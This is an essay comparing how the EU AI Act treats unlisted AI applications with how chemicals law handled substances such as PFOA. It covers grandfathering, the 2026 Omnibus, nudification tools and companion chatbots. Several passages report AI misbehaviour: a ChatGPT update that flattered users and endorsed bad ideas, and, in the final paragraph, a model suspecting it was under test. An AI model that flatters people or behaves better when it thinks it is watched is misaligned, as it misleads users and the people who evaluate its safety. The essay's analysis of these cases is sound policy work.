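The text leaves some doubt about whether minor updates end the exemption. The article removes it after "significant changes", but the preamble says sales may continue as long as the design "remains unchanged". The article's more lenient wording should apply, because the article has legal force and the preamble only helps to interpret it.

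Exempt systems may also benefit from the delay. Article 6 does not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027, and it requires providers to write their assessment before they sell the system. On a plain reading, a CV converter already on sale by then never needs an assessment, and it may never appear in the database.

Other old systems get a deadline instead of an open-ended exemption.

| On the market before | Type of system | Must comply by |
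|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2026 | Systems that generate content (duty to mark it) | 2 December 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Parts of the EU's own large databases, such as those for borders | 31 December 2030 |
| The cut-off for high-risk systems | High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| The cut-off for high-risk systems | All other high-risk systems | No date, unless the design changes significantly |

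Only the bottom row resembles TSCA, under which old chemicals could also stay on sale without limit. The other rows show that lawmakers could phase in old products but chose not to for private high-risk systems.

The Omnibus moved the start dates six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a news report by an association of privacy professionals, more than 110 European businesses and others had lobbied for a two-year pause.

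The businesses had a case for delay. Providers can show that they comply by following official technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers found that the first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, with the rest still in development. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. If the duties had started on time, companies would have been penalised for failing requirements that nobody had spelled out. But Parliament and the Council could have postponed the duties without also moving the cut-off for grandfathering.

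### Rules that sort by size

The AI Act has a second set of rules, for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These rules sort models by capability, using the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. All providers must document their models. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model poses "systemic" risk, and its provider must also evaluate it and reduce the dangers.

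Two American states use similar thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also puts its main duties on developers above that revenue. SB 53 requires developers above the revenue threshold to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

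None of these laws covers what a smaller company builds on top of a model. The maker of the fitness chatbot probably rents its model from one of the largest developers, so someone has tested the model for its ability to help make weapons or attack computer networks. Those tests are valuable, but they weren't designed to check whether the chatbot gives bad advice about knee injuries. A product that hurts its users one at a time can stay below the threshold for "catastrophic" harm indefinitely.

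### Why the drafters left the rest alone

The European Commission favors a closed list mainly because it considers it proportionate: heavy duties fall on the uses that can do serious damage, and providers of other systems don't have to pay for documents that protect nobody. A closed list also has the same effect in all 27 EU countries, and a small company can read it without hiring a lawyer, at least in clear cases.

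These are good reasons for not giving every system the full set of duties, but weaker reasons for imposing none at all. The drafters knew that some unlisted systems do harm. The preamble to the Omnibus gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, whose biases can restrict people's rights or shut some groups out of public services. In response, the amendment lets providers of such systems use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, to look for bias, but states that this "does not create any obligation" to look.

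The drafters also relied on general law. The Act leaves consumer protection, product safety and data protection law in place, and EU law against discrimination in hiring covers employers whatever software they use. The Act's preamble calls the EU's general product safety rules a "safety net" for products that are not high-risk, although it is less clear how far those rules cover an app with no physical product attached. New liability rules, which cover software, let people claim compensation for injuries from defective products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can ease the burden of proof when the technology is too complex for the injured person to explain.

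Most of this law applies after someone is hurt and can show why. The main exception is data protection law, which requires a company to assess the risks in advance if it plans to use personal data in ways that are likely to endanger people's rights. Large-scale use of health data is a standard example, so a popular fitness chatbot that stores users' weight, injuries and heart rate would probably need an assessment. The assessment would cover what the company does with the data, but little or nothing about whether the exercise advice is sound. The company would not normally have to publish it or send it to anyone.

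## How an unlisted AI application comes to be regulated

If an unlisted application turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can add its use to Annex III, or Parliament and the Council can pass a new law. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, may also be able to act against the individual product. Each of these steps depends on evidence of harm, which the Act rarely requires the provider of an unlisted application to supply.

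### Adding a use to the list

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III by "delegated act", a decision that changes part of a law without the full legislative procedure. Parliament and the Council do not have to vote for it, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. Under the amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the use must fall within one of the annex's eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

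To compare risks, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether those affected can opt out, whether the harm is reversible, how large the benefits are, and whether other EU law already deals with the problem. Past harm and "significant concerns" that harm is likely both count, so the Commission can list a use before anyone is hurt. It does not have to show that every milder measure would fail, as EPA had to with asbestos. But it still carries the burden of proof and has to find the evidence itself.

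The Commission cannot add a use to the list if it falls outside the eight existing areas, however dangerous it is. Exercise coaching, for example, does not clearly fit any of them. Adding an area requires a new law, and the Commission does not have to report on whether a new area is needed until 2 August 2028, and every four years after that. Adding a use to the list is therefore a quick remedy only for uses that resemble those the drafters had already considered.

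Even if the Commission adds a use to the list, the change might not cover products already on sale. On a plain reading of the grandfathering rule, for a use listed in 2029, a private system that went on sale before 2 December 2027 would stay exempt until its design changed significantly.

### The first annual review

Article 112 requires the Commission to review Annex III and the list of banned practices every year. The Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026) came out on 20 May 2026 and added nothing to Annex III. The Commission has not yet used its power to add a use, and its second review is due this year.

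The Commission first asked the member states for evidence, and many of them saw no need for changes. It also held a public consultation, which drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from business and other associations, 56 from civil society groups and five from consumer organisations. About a fifth of respondents wanted new uses or areas added.

Its third source was the OECD's database of AI incidents, which software compiles mostly from news reports. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 and selected about 1,100 for closer study. About a third of those fell within the areas of Annex III. Listed uses already covered many of these, but they did not cover a "considerable number", including political disinformation campaigns. The Commission marked the uncovered incidents for monitoring. It acknowledged that the database was incomplete and that its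 summaries were often too short to classify an incident.

The Commission sorted every incident into one of six groups: outside the Act's scope, product-safety law, transparency duties, hypothetical risks, possible bans, and the eight areas of Annex III. No group covered unlisted applications that had harmed someone outside those areas but did not seem bad enough to ban. This gap follows from the law, because the annual review does not cover new areas, but it means that nobody was counting such cases.

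The Commission sometimes treated a lack of reports as a sign of low risk. It concluded that AI tools for independent learning mostly do not belong on the list, partly because it had found no incidents involving them, though a tutoring program that taught children badly would be unlikely to produce an incident. One member state proposed listing AI that helps authorities decide on driving licences, firearms permits and similar applications. The Commission found "scant evidence" for this, but two months later Parliament and the Council cited biased permit-scoring tools as an example of harm in the preamble to the Omnibus.

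Member states also argued that it was too early to change the list, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and nobody had experience with them. That was reasonable in 2025, but the Omnibus has since postponed those rules by sixteen months, so it will take longer to gain that experience.

### What the authorities can see and do

Article 73 of the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so it does not cover unlisted applications, even though the Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious injury caused by any AI system. Providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report, or 10 after a death. The duty does not apply to providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption, and it will not apply to any Annex III system until December 2027.

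Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model of this kind, the AI Office may learn of a death linked to the chatbot. A company that uses another provider's model does not have this reporting duty.

An authority that has reason to think a system is dangerous can investigate it under Article 79, whether or not it is high-risk. However, the investigation covers whether the system complies with the Act, and if it doesn't, the authority can order the provider to fix or withdraw it, normally within 15 working days. An unlisted application has almost no requirements to meet, so it will usually pass. Article 82 lets authorities act against dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if those systems are high-risk.

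An authority might try to rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act extends to AI systems and which provides for the withdrawal of products that pose a serious risk. A provider would probably reply that Article 82 of the Act shows lawmakers meant to limit that power to high-risk systems.

| Route | Who supplies the evidence | Does it reach unlisted applications? |
|---|---|---|
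| New use in Annex III (Article 7) | The Commission | Only within the eight areas |
| Annual review (Article 112) | Member states, respondents and news reports | Partly |
| Serious-incident report (Article 73) | The provider | No |
| Order to a system that breaks the Act (Article 79) | The authority | Only for a breach of a ban or a transparency duty |
| Order to a dangerous system that complies (Article 82) | The authority | No |
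| Complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | Only about a breach |

The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole enforcer for most systems whose maker also develops the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to step in, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

### Nudification tools

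A nudification tool turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic fake nude. The harm was publicly known well before the AI Act existed. An app called DeepNude appeared in June 2019. Its developer withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies spread. In October 2020 the security firm Sensity reported that users of a bot on the messaging service Telegram had shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In September 2023 more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that local teenagers were sharing such images of them.

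The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The Act required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake, which does little to help a girl whose classmates are sharing one. Its bans on manipulation did not cover nudification tools because, as the European Commission explains, they concern systems that manipulate people into harmful behaviour, and a nudification tool does not influence its victim's behaviour.

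In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which was mainly meant to delay and simplify the Act and included no ban on these tools. In late December, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

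From there the law moved quickly:

- By March, the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, as Bertuzzi reports. Lawmakers and governments were already pressing for a new one.
- On 7 May, negotiators agreed to put a ban in the Omnibus, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), a Portuguese government summary.
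- On 20 May, the Commission's annual review identified a "potential regulatory gap" on these tools, thirteen days after the deal to close it.
- In June, Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament reports.
- On 2 December, the ban took effect.

The ban covers tools meant to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and tools meant to make sexual images of children. It also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the preamble by the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they "demonstrably" prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Unlike most rules on unlisted applications, this standard gives providers a reason to test their products. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover,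 whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without payment, according to *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The only safeguard was a tick-box confirming consent. Because the woman did not exist, the test images did not break any ban on non-consensual images, but the test is good evidence that the sites would do the same to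 a real person.

It is too early to call the ban a failure on its first day. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading. But Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to a Green party press release, APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). Many of these sites also operate from outside the EU.

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character, and some people use one for emotional support. Early action against one in the EU came under data protection law rather than the AI Act. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop using Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check and posed risks to children. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025.

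In March 2023 the Belgian press reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, claiming the product had contributed to his death. Two families in Texas sued the same company in December. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who confided in ChatGPT, a general assistant, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI over the conversations that August.

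These cases do not prove that the chatbots caused the deaths. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, including hers, so no jury decided the question. Most of the evidence that made the cases public came from the families, who found the conversations on their children's devices and accounts.

On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without first accusing a company of breaking the law. The orders are the clearest example in either case of a regulator requiring companies to produce evidence, but they do not themselves limit a product.

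The first binding rules came from the states. New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to signs that a user is suicidal, and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires similar measures and adds protections for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services. These reports will give the state some regular data, although a company that is poor at detecting suicidal users will report few referrals.

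In November 2025, before California's law took effect, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably pushed it to do more than either state law required.

One EU member state asked whether self-help chatbots that are not medical devices should count as high-risk, and many consultation respondents raised the same concern. The European Commission replied that most of these chatbots did not fit any use in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. It pointed instead to the rules on medical devices and emotion recognition, and to the bans on manipulation, which might cover the worst cases. The Commission decided to monitor the rest and gather more evidence. Smith (2026), a critic of this decision, calls therapy chatbots "the problem it couldn't classify" in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*.

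The Commission also mentioned the Act's disclosure duty for chatbots, which has applied since August 2026. The duty may help someone who does not realise they are talking to a machine, but it would probably not have helped Setzer, because Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

Article 7 may not help here, even if the Commission changes its mind. The Commission could perhaps place a mental-health chatbot under essential services, which covers some healthcare uses. A chatbot that plays a teenager's girlfriend does not fit any of the eight areas, so regulating it as high-risk would probably take a new law.

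### How long correction took

The time to the first binding rule depends heavily on the date you count from, as it did for PFOA. The table counts only rules on the tools themselves. It excludes laws against sharing fake nudes, which are older in some places but bind the person who shares the image, not the seller of the tool. It also excludes orders against single companies, such as Italy's against Replika.

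| First evidence | First binding rule | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude appears, June 2019 | EU ban applies, December 2026 | 7 years 5 months |
| Grok wave begins, December 2025 | EU ban applies, December 2026 | 11 months |
| Press reports the Belgian death, March 2023 | New York's law, November 2025 | 2 years 7 months |
| Setzer dies, February 2024 | New York's law, November 2025 | 1 year 8 months |
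| Setzer dies, February 2024 | California's law, January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
| Setzer dies, February 2024 | EU rule written for companion chatbots | None after 2 years 9 months |

The fairest figure for nudification tools is seven years and five months, because DeepNude's purpose and harm were both obvious. The eleven-month figure measures how quickly lawmakers reacted once the problem reached a major social network. The fairest starting point for companion chatbots is less clear. The Belgian case came first, but it was a single report about an adult, and the later laws responded mainly to the deaths of teenagers.

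These delays are all far shorter than the 43 years or more for PFOA. But the PFOA figures start from evidence in company files, while the AI delays start from what the press or the courts made public. Nobody outside the AI companies knows when their staff first saw signs of trouble. If lawsuits bring out internal documents, as they did with DuPont, the AI delays may turn out to be longer.

In both cases regulation came through new legislation, not the listing power. The nudification ban was also partly a matter of luck, because Parliament and the Council were already amending the Act for other reasons when the Grok scandal broke, and they could add a ban to a text that industry badly wanted passed. A separate law would probably have taken longer, since the original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Nothing comparable happened for companion chatbots, and the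 EU still has no rule written for them.

### Harms that make the news and harms that don't

A defender of the system can cite these cases as evidence that it works. No law can foresee every use, and a ban on nudification tools or a rule for companion chatbots written in 2019 might have been poorly targeted. Once the harm was widely known, legislators on both sides of the Atlantic passed binding rules within about two years. Until then, data protection law and private lawsuits filled some of the gap. If most unlisted applications are harmless, reacting to the few that are not is cheaper than testing them all.

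The people harmed first bore the consequences of the delay. DeepNude's successors had years to improve and find customers, and the Almendralejo images circulated while the Act was still being negotiated. Public evidence was available in both cases, so slow reactions explain at least part of the delay.

These two cases are also a poor sample for judging how well the system corrects itself, because they are famous. Victims can recognise themselves in a fake nude, and a chatbot leaves a written record. Some of the victims were also unusually well placed to be heard. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and concluded that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That phrase is broad, and the searches found live manipulated images of only eight members,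 all women, but lawmakers still had personal reasons to take this harm seriously. The paper also criticises EU rules for acting only after the damage is done and relying on victims to find and report it.

Many people harmed by software see nothing they could report. Respondents to the Commission's consultation pointed out that Annex III does not clearly cover tools that landlords use to screen tenants. Suppose such a tool wrongly rejects 8% of applicants from one ethnic group and 4% of everyone else. Each rejected applicant sees one refusal, which could have many explanations, and if flats are scarce, a fair tool would have refused most of them too. Finding the difference requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the landlords and the provider hold the records. The AI Act does not require the provider to make that comparison, or to report a difference if it finds one.

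## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI holds and where it fails

A tenant who cannot tell that a screening tool is biased is in much the same position as the residents near DuPont's plant in the 1980s. Several writers have compared AI with toxic chemicals for similar reasons, while others reject the conclusions people draw from such comparisons.

### Those who draw the comparison

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes the comparison at the greatest length. The essayist argues that some harms from AI will build up over years of small exposures, as with PFAS, and that nobody will be able to say which individuals AI harmed. The essayist also argues that companies that profit from the product will hold most of the evidence.

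The essayist's main lesson is about measuring risk. In the 1970s, American agencies reached very different estimates of a chemical's risk from the same studies because each extrapolated from them differently. In 1983, the National Research Council advised agencies to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. The essayist thinks AI developers blur the two when they declare a model fit for release, because the choice of test may already have determined the conclusion.

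Other writers worry that AI will be hard to remove. According to the same essay, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain has compared AI to asbestos, which was useful, invisibly embedded and very hard to clean up. Go Make Things' *AI is the asbestos of the web* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI the asbestos "we are shoveling into the walls of our society". Doctorow expects employers to replace people with systems that cannot do the job, and the skilled staff to be gone by the time the systems fail. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* calls plastics the closer match because they spread into almost every product before anyone worried about the waste. The essay recommends the AI Act as a guide because it makes entry to the EU market depend on reducing risks. The Act does this for high-risk systems but not for unlisted applications, whose spread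 is most like that of plastics.

A few writers draw on chemicals law. The blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation* imagines a version of REACH for well-defined applications such as facial recognition. Companies would register their systems, test them under agreed protocols, and share data and costs. The blogger concedes that sharing would work only among applications with similar data needs, which may be few. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites REACH among its precedents for a government register of the most capable AI models. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it, and customers could use only registered models. This is close to "no data, no market", though developers would not have to meet any safety standard. The register would also leave out most products that smaller companies build on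 those models.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, looked at seven regulated fields for lessons about AI that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing it. They judged biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides the most similar to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The precedent they draw on is the stricter part of chemical law, under which a substance is checked before it is sold.

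Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, treats chemical law more as a warning. Regulators can measure a toxic chemical and set a permitted level more easily than they can tell a developer to make a system fair, so they tend to overlook harms that nobody can count. Risk regulation also usually assumes that people will use the product, and tries to fix it. It seldom compensates the injured, and without lawsuits regulators lose a source of information. In the PFOA case, for example, a lawyer brought EPA its most important evidence. Legal Planet's post on PFAS attributes the failure to control toxic chemicals largely to environmental law's embrace of risk-based regulation over the past forty years. The AI Act also sorts products by risk.

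### Those who reject it

The opponents mostly attack the precautionary principle, the idea that caution is justified when a new product might do serious harm and the science is uncertain. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that a precautionary rule treats algorithms as guilty until proven innocent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues more generally that the urge to legislate for new technology often "outruns its justification".

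*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank AEI, argues that existing risk rules were designed for an earlier generation of AI and do not suit large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. AEI prefers rules for specific applications, which is roughly what Annex III provides. This approach leaves open what should happen to applications that no rule covers.

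The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, compares an AI model to a word processor. He argues that the maker of either cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it for harm, and that a law requiring this would leave the field to big companies with large legal teams.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, favouring many defences spread across society over a single point of control. The education researcher Stephen Downes summarises their objections to drastic intervention: it restricts people because of anticipated harms, burdens those not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

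The first objection is hard to apply to untested products. EPA could rarely demonstrate a chemical's harm because companies did not have to produce the data. Narayanan and Kapoor seem aware of this problem, since they call for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal" in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument is therefore stronger against bans and licences than against a duty to produce evidence.

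An analogy can also mislead people who never examine it. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* catalogues 55 analogies for AI, including "societal pollutant", and reports that comparisons with asbestos strongly influenced early debates on nanotechnology. It treats analogies as more or less suitable for a given purpose. The purpose here is only to judge whether a presumption of safety is more dangerous for AI than it was for chemicals. Such a presumption is dangerous if its mistakes spread widely, stay hidden or are hard to correct.

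| Feature | Industrial chemicals | AI applications | A presumption of safety is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law lists | A substance with a fixed identity | A use, and one model can serve thousands | More dangerous for AI |
| Change after sale | None | Frequent updates, good and bad | Less dangerous if someone monitors the product, more if nobody does |
| Reversibility | Persistent ones stay for decades | The provider can switch off a service but cannot recall a downloaded model | Less dangerous for services, nearly as bad for downloads |
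| Speed of exposure | Usually years or decades | Sometimes days or months | More dangerous for AI |
| Visibility of harm | Often slow and hard to trace | Some harms leave a record, others appear only in statistics | Less dangerous for recorded harms, at least as bad for the rest |
| Tests | Agreed protocols with known limits | Good for prediction tools, weak for general chatbots | More dangerous for general chatbots |

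### Substances and uses

Formaldehyde is the same molecule in a German plywood factory and a Texan one, so evidence about its hazards from one place holds in the other. Chemical law therefore attaches files and restrictions to the substance, whoever makes it.

Chemical regulators also have to consider uses. EPA must judge a new chemical under its "intended, known, and reasonably foreseen" circumstances of use. Engler (2026) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler* that ambiguity in this phrase is one of the main difficulties in EPA's reviews. But EPA at least knows which substance it is reviewing, and if a company finds a new use for an old solvent, the existing hazard data still apply.

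The AI Act's list of uses offers no comparable basis for predicting harm. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that a single model can help choose job applicants, write children's stories, draft legal documents and write code. The concerns differ by use and include discrimination, invented legal citations and insecure software. These applications share only technical properties, such as the model's size, which are poor guides to harm. A company can turn a fitness chatbot into a sleep coach by rewriting a paragraph of instructions, and evidence that the exercise advice was sound would be little help in judging the sleep advice.

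AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the list even harder to apply. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that an agent whose tasks change does not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk system and general-purpose model. For example, an office agent might tidy a calendar and then shortlist job applicants, but only the second task is on the list.

A shared model has one advantage that chemicals lack, since a single improvement to it can benefit every application built on it. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* explains that the Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give the companies that build on them the information they need. Howard is right that a model's maker cannot foresee every use, but the company selling the fitness chatbot does not have that excuse, since it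 chose the use itself.

On balance, the open-ended range of AI uses makes a presumption of safety more dangerous for AI than for chemicals. TSCA applied its presumption to a list of substances that EPA could count and, in principle, work through. The AI Act's presumption extends to uses that nobody has thought of yet, and regulators can often learn little about one use from evidence about another.

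### Updates

A software company can improve or worsen every customer's product overnight, whereas a chemical manufacturer cannot change the solvent it has already sold. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company's routine tests had missed the problem. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

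Updates therefore make mistakes much easier to correct, but they also make evidence go out of date. A sound 1981 study of PFOA still describes PFOA, while a study of a chatbot may describe a version that no longer exists. The forever-chemicals essayist calls this a weak point of the comparison, since minor tweaks can significantly change how safe a model is. A company that rents its model may even find its product behaving differently when the company has changed nothing.

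A single test before sale is therefore less useful for AI than for a chemical, so it matters less if the law doesn't require one. Monitoring the product in use is more important. If a company does this and fixes the problems it finds, presuming its product safe is less dangerous than it was for chemicals. But the AI Act does not require providers of unlisted applications to monitor them, and without monitoring, a product that was harmless at launch can become harmful without anyone outside the company noticing.

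### Taking a product back

Some PFOA stays in a person's blood for years after exposure ends, whereas the provider of an online AI service can switch it off within a day.

A developer can no longer take an AI model out of circulation once people can download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run it. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Copies of DeepNude also remained available after its developer withdrew it.

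Model weights are still not quite like a persistent chemical, because a downloaded model has no effect until someone runs it, whereas PFOA in groundwater reaches people through their tap water. Authorities can still act against websites, app stores and users, but enforcement can be incomplete, as when some nudification sites stayed open on the first day of the EU's ban.

Even a hosted service can be hard to give up. When OpenAI removed an older model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Just Security's argument about plastics, that a material is harder to remove once a whole economy depends on it, applies here too. A firm that dismissed its translators cannot bring them back by cancelling a software subscription. However, the essays on asbestos and plastics are both forecasts, and most companies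 could probably drop a CV converter in a week.

Switching off a product prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done, so it matters how many people the product reached first. Presuming that a hosted AI service is safe is clearly less dangerous than presuming the same of a persistent chemical, but presuming it of a downloadable model is nearly as dangerous.

### How fast exposure grows

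DuPont had been using PFOA for about 25 years before scientists reported it in pooled human blood. Factories have to be built, and goods have to travel and wear out, before a chemical reaches many people, but software doesn't have this delay. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while EU governments and Parliament were still negotiating the AI Act. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about one person in ten.

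ChatGPT is an exception, since most unlisted applications probably have few users, just as companies make many listed chemicals in tiny amounts. But REACH requires more data as a company's tonnage of a chemical grows, while the AI Act adds no requirements for an unlisted application when its users grow from a thousand to ten million.

People have more choice about some AI products than about a pollutant, since they decide whether to open a chatbot. They have less choice about a tool that a landlord or employer uses on them, and often they do not know it is there. According to Just Security, almost 65% of Americans fail to recognise when they are using AI.

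AI compares worst with chemicals on speed. Grok made millions of sexualised images in under two weeks, while the Commission reviews its list of high-risk uses once a year. A regulator that took ten years over a chemical might still have acted before most of the exposure happened, but most of the exposure to a popular AI application could be over by then.

### Who can see the harm

Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and a patient with kidney cancer cannot tell whether PFOA caused it. Kaminski notes that the law tends to treat harms as risks when the injury comes long after the act or when the causation is unclear.

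Many AI harms have neither problem, which is why families and journalists could document the nudification and chatbot cases without access to company files.

Other AI harms are closer to low-dose poisoning. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* contrasts a system that openly rejects a candidate with one that always ranks certain candidates a little lower. The second can do just as much damage over a career and is far harder to notice. It is also unclear what counts as a dose of AI. For companion chatbots, nobody has settled whether to count hours, messages or the intimacy of the conversation. Radiation can be measured, but estimates of its risk still depend on what regulators assume about small doses. They have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Assuming instead that exposure below some threshold is harmless can change the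 estimate by orders of magnitude.

Chemicals leave a physical trace, so independent scientists with the right instrument found an unexplained fluorine compound in human blood without needing 3M's permission. A tenant-screening tool leaves no such trace in the people it screens, but its provider could rerun ten thousand old applications in an afternoon, altering only the details that hint at ethnicity, and see whether the results differ. Nobody can repeat a town's exposure to PFOA with one detail changed. Statistical harm from AI is therefore easier to find than chemical harm for people with access to the system, and harder for everyone else.

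Presuming safety is less dangerous when victims can recognise the harm and show it to others. When the harm is visible only in the provider's data, AI resembles PFOA before the lawsuits, except that outsiders are less likely to find the evidence by chance.

### What a test can prove

Since 1981, OECD member countries have agreed to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratories followed common guidelines. A company can therefore test a chemical in one country and use the results in another, and officials know what each test involved.

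An agreed test method can still be a poor guide to human health. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) stresses the scientific limits of animal tests and finds that regulators under REACH still rely on them heavily. Officials must still guess from the effects of a large dose in a rat what a small dose will do to a person, and the guesses of American agencies in the 1970s differed widely.

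Testers can evaluate a product without understanding why it works. Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* quotes a statement from the leaflet for the wakefulness drug Provigil that the drug's mechanism is unknown. Developers' inability to fully explain their AI models therefore does not by itself make testing pointless.

How informative an AI test can be depends on the type of system. Wang and Barocas distinguish predictive AI, which developers train for one task such as scoring loan applicants, from generative AI, which they train on broad patterns and then adapt to many tasks. Evaluators can test a predictive system on past cases that have known outcomes and that the developer kept out of training. The test has a clear target and a limited range of inputs, and other evaluators can repeat it. It compares well with a toxicity study in these respects, and it does not require extrapolating from rats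 to humans.

A general chatbot has no single task to test. Evaluators use standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, that are often very different from what people ask in practice. Results also change with the instructions and extra training that each customer adds.

Developers have not settled how to report such tests either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, found "little consistency" in the details that companies publish. *AILuminate* (2025), an attempt at a common benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts harmful responses into categories. It states that these were not developed for "assessing the risk of actual harm", which makes the benchmark similar to a chemical test that measures hazard but not exposure.

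Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it will behave in use.

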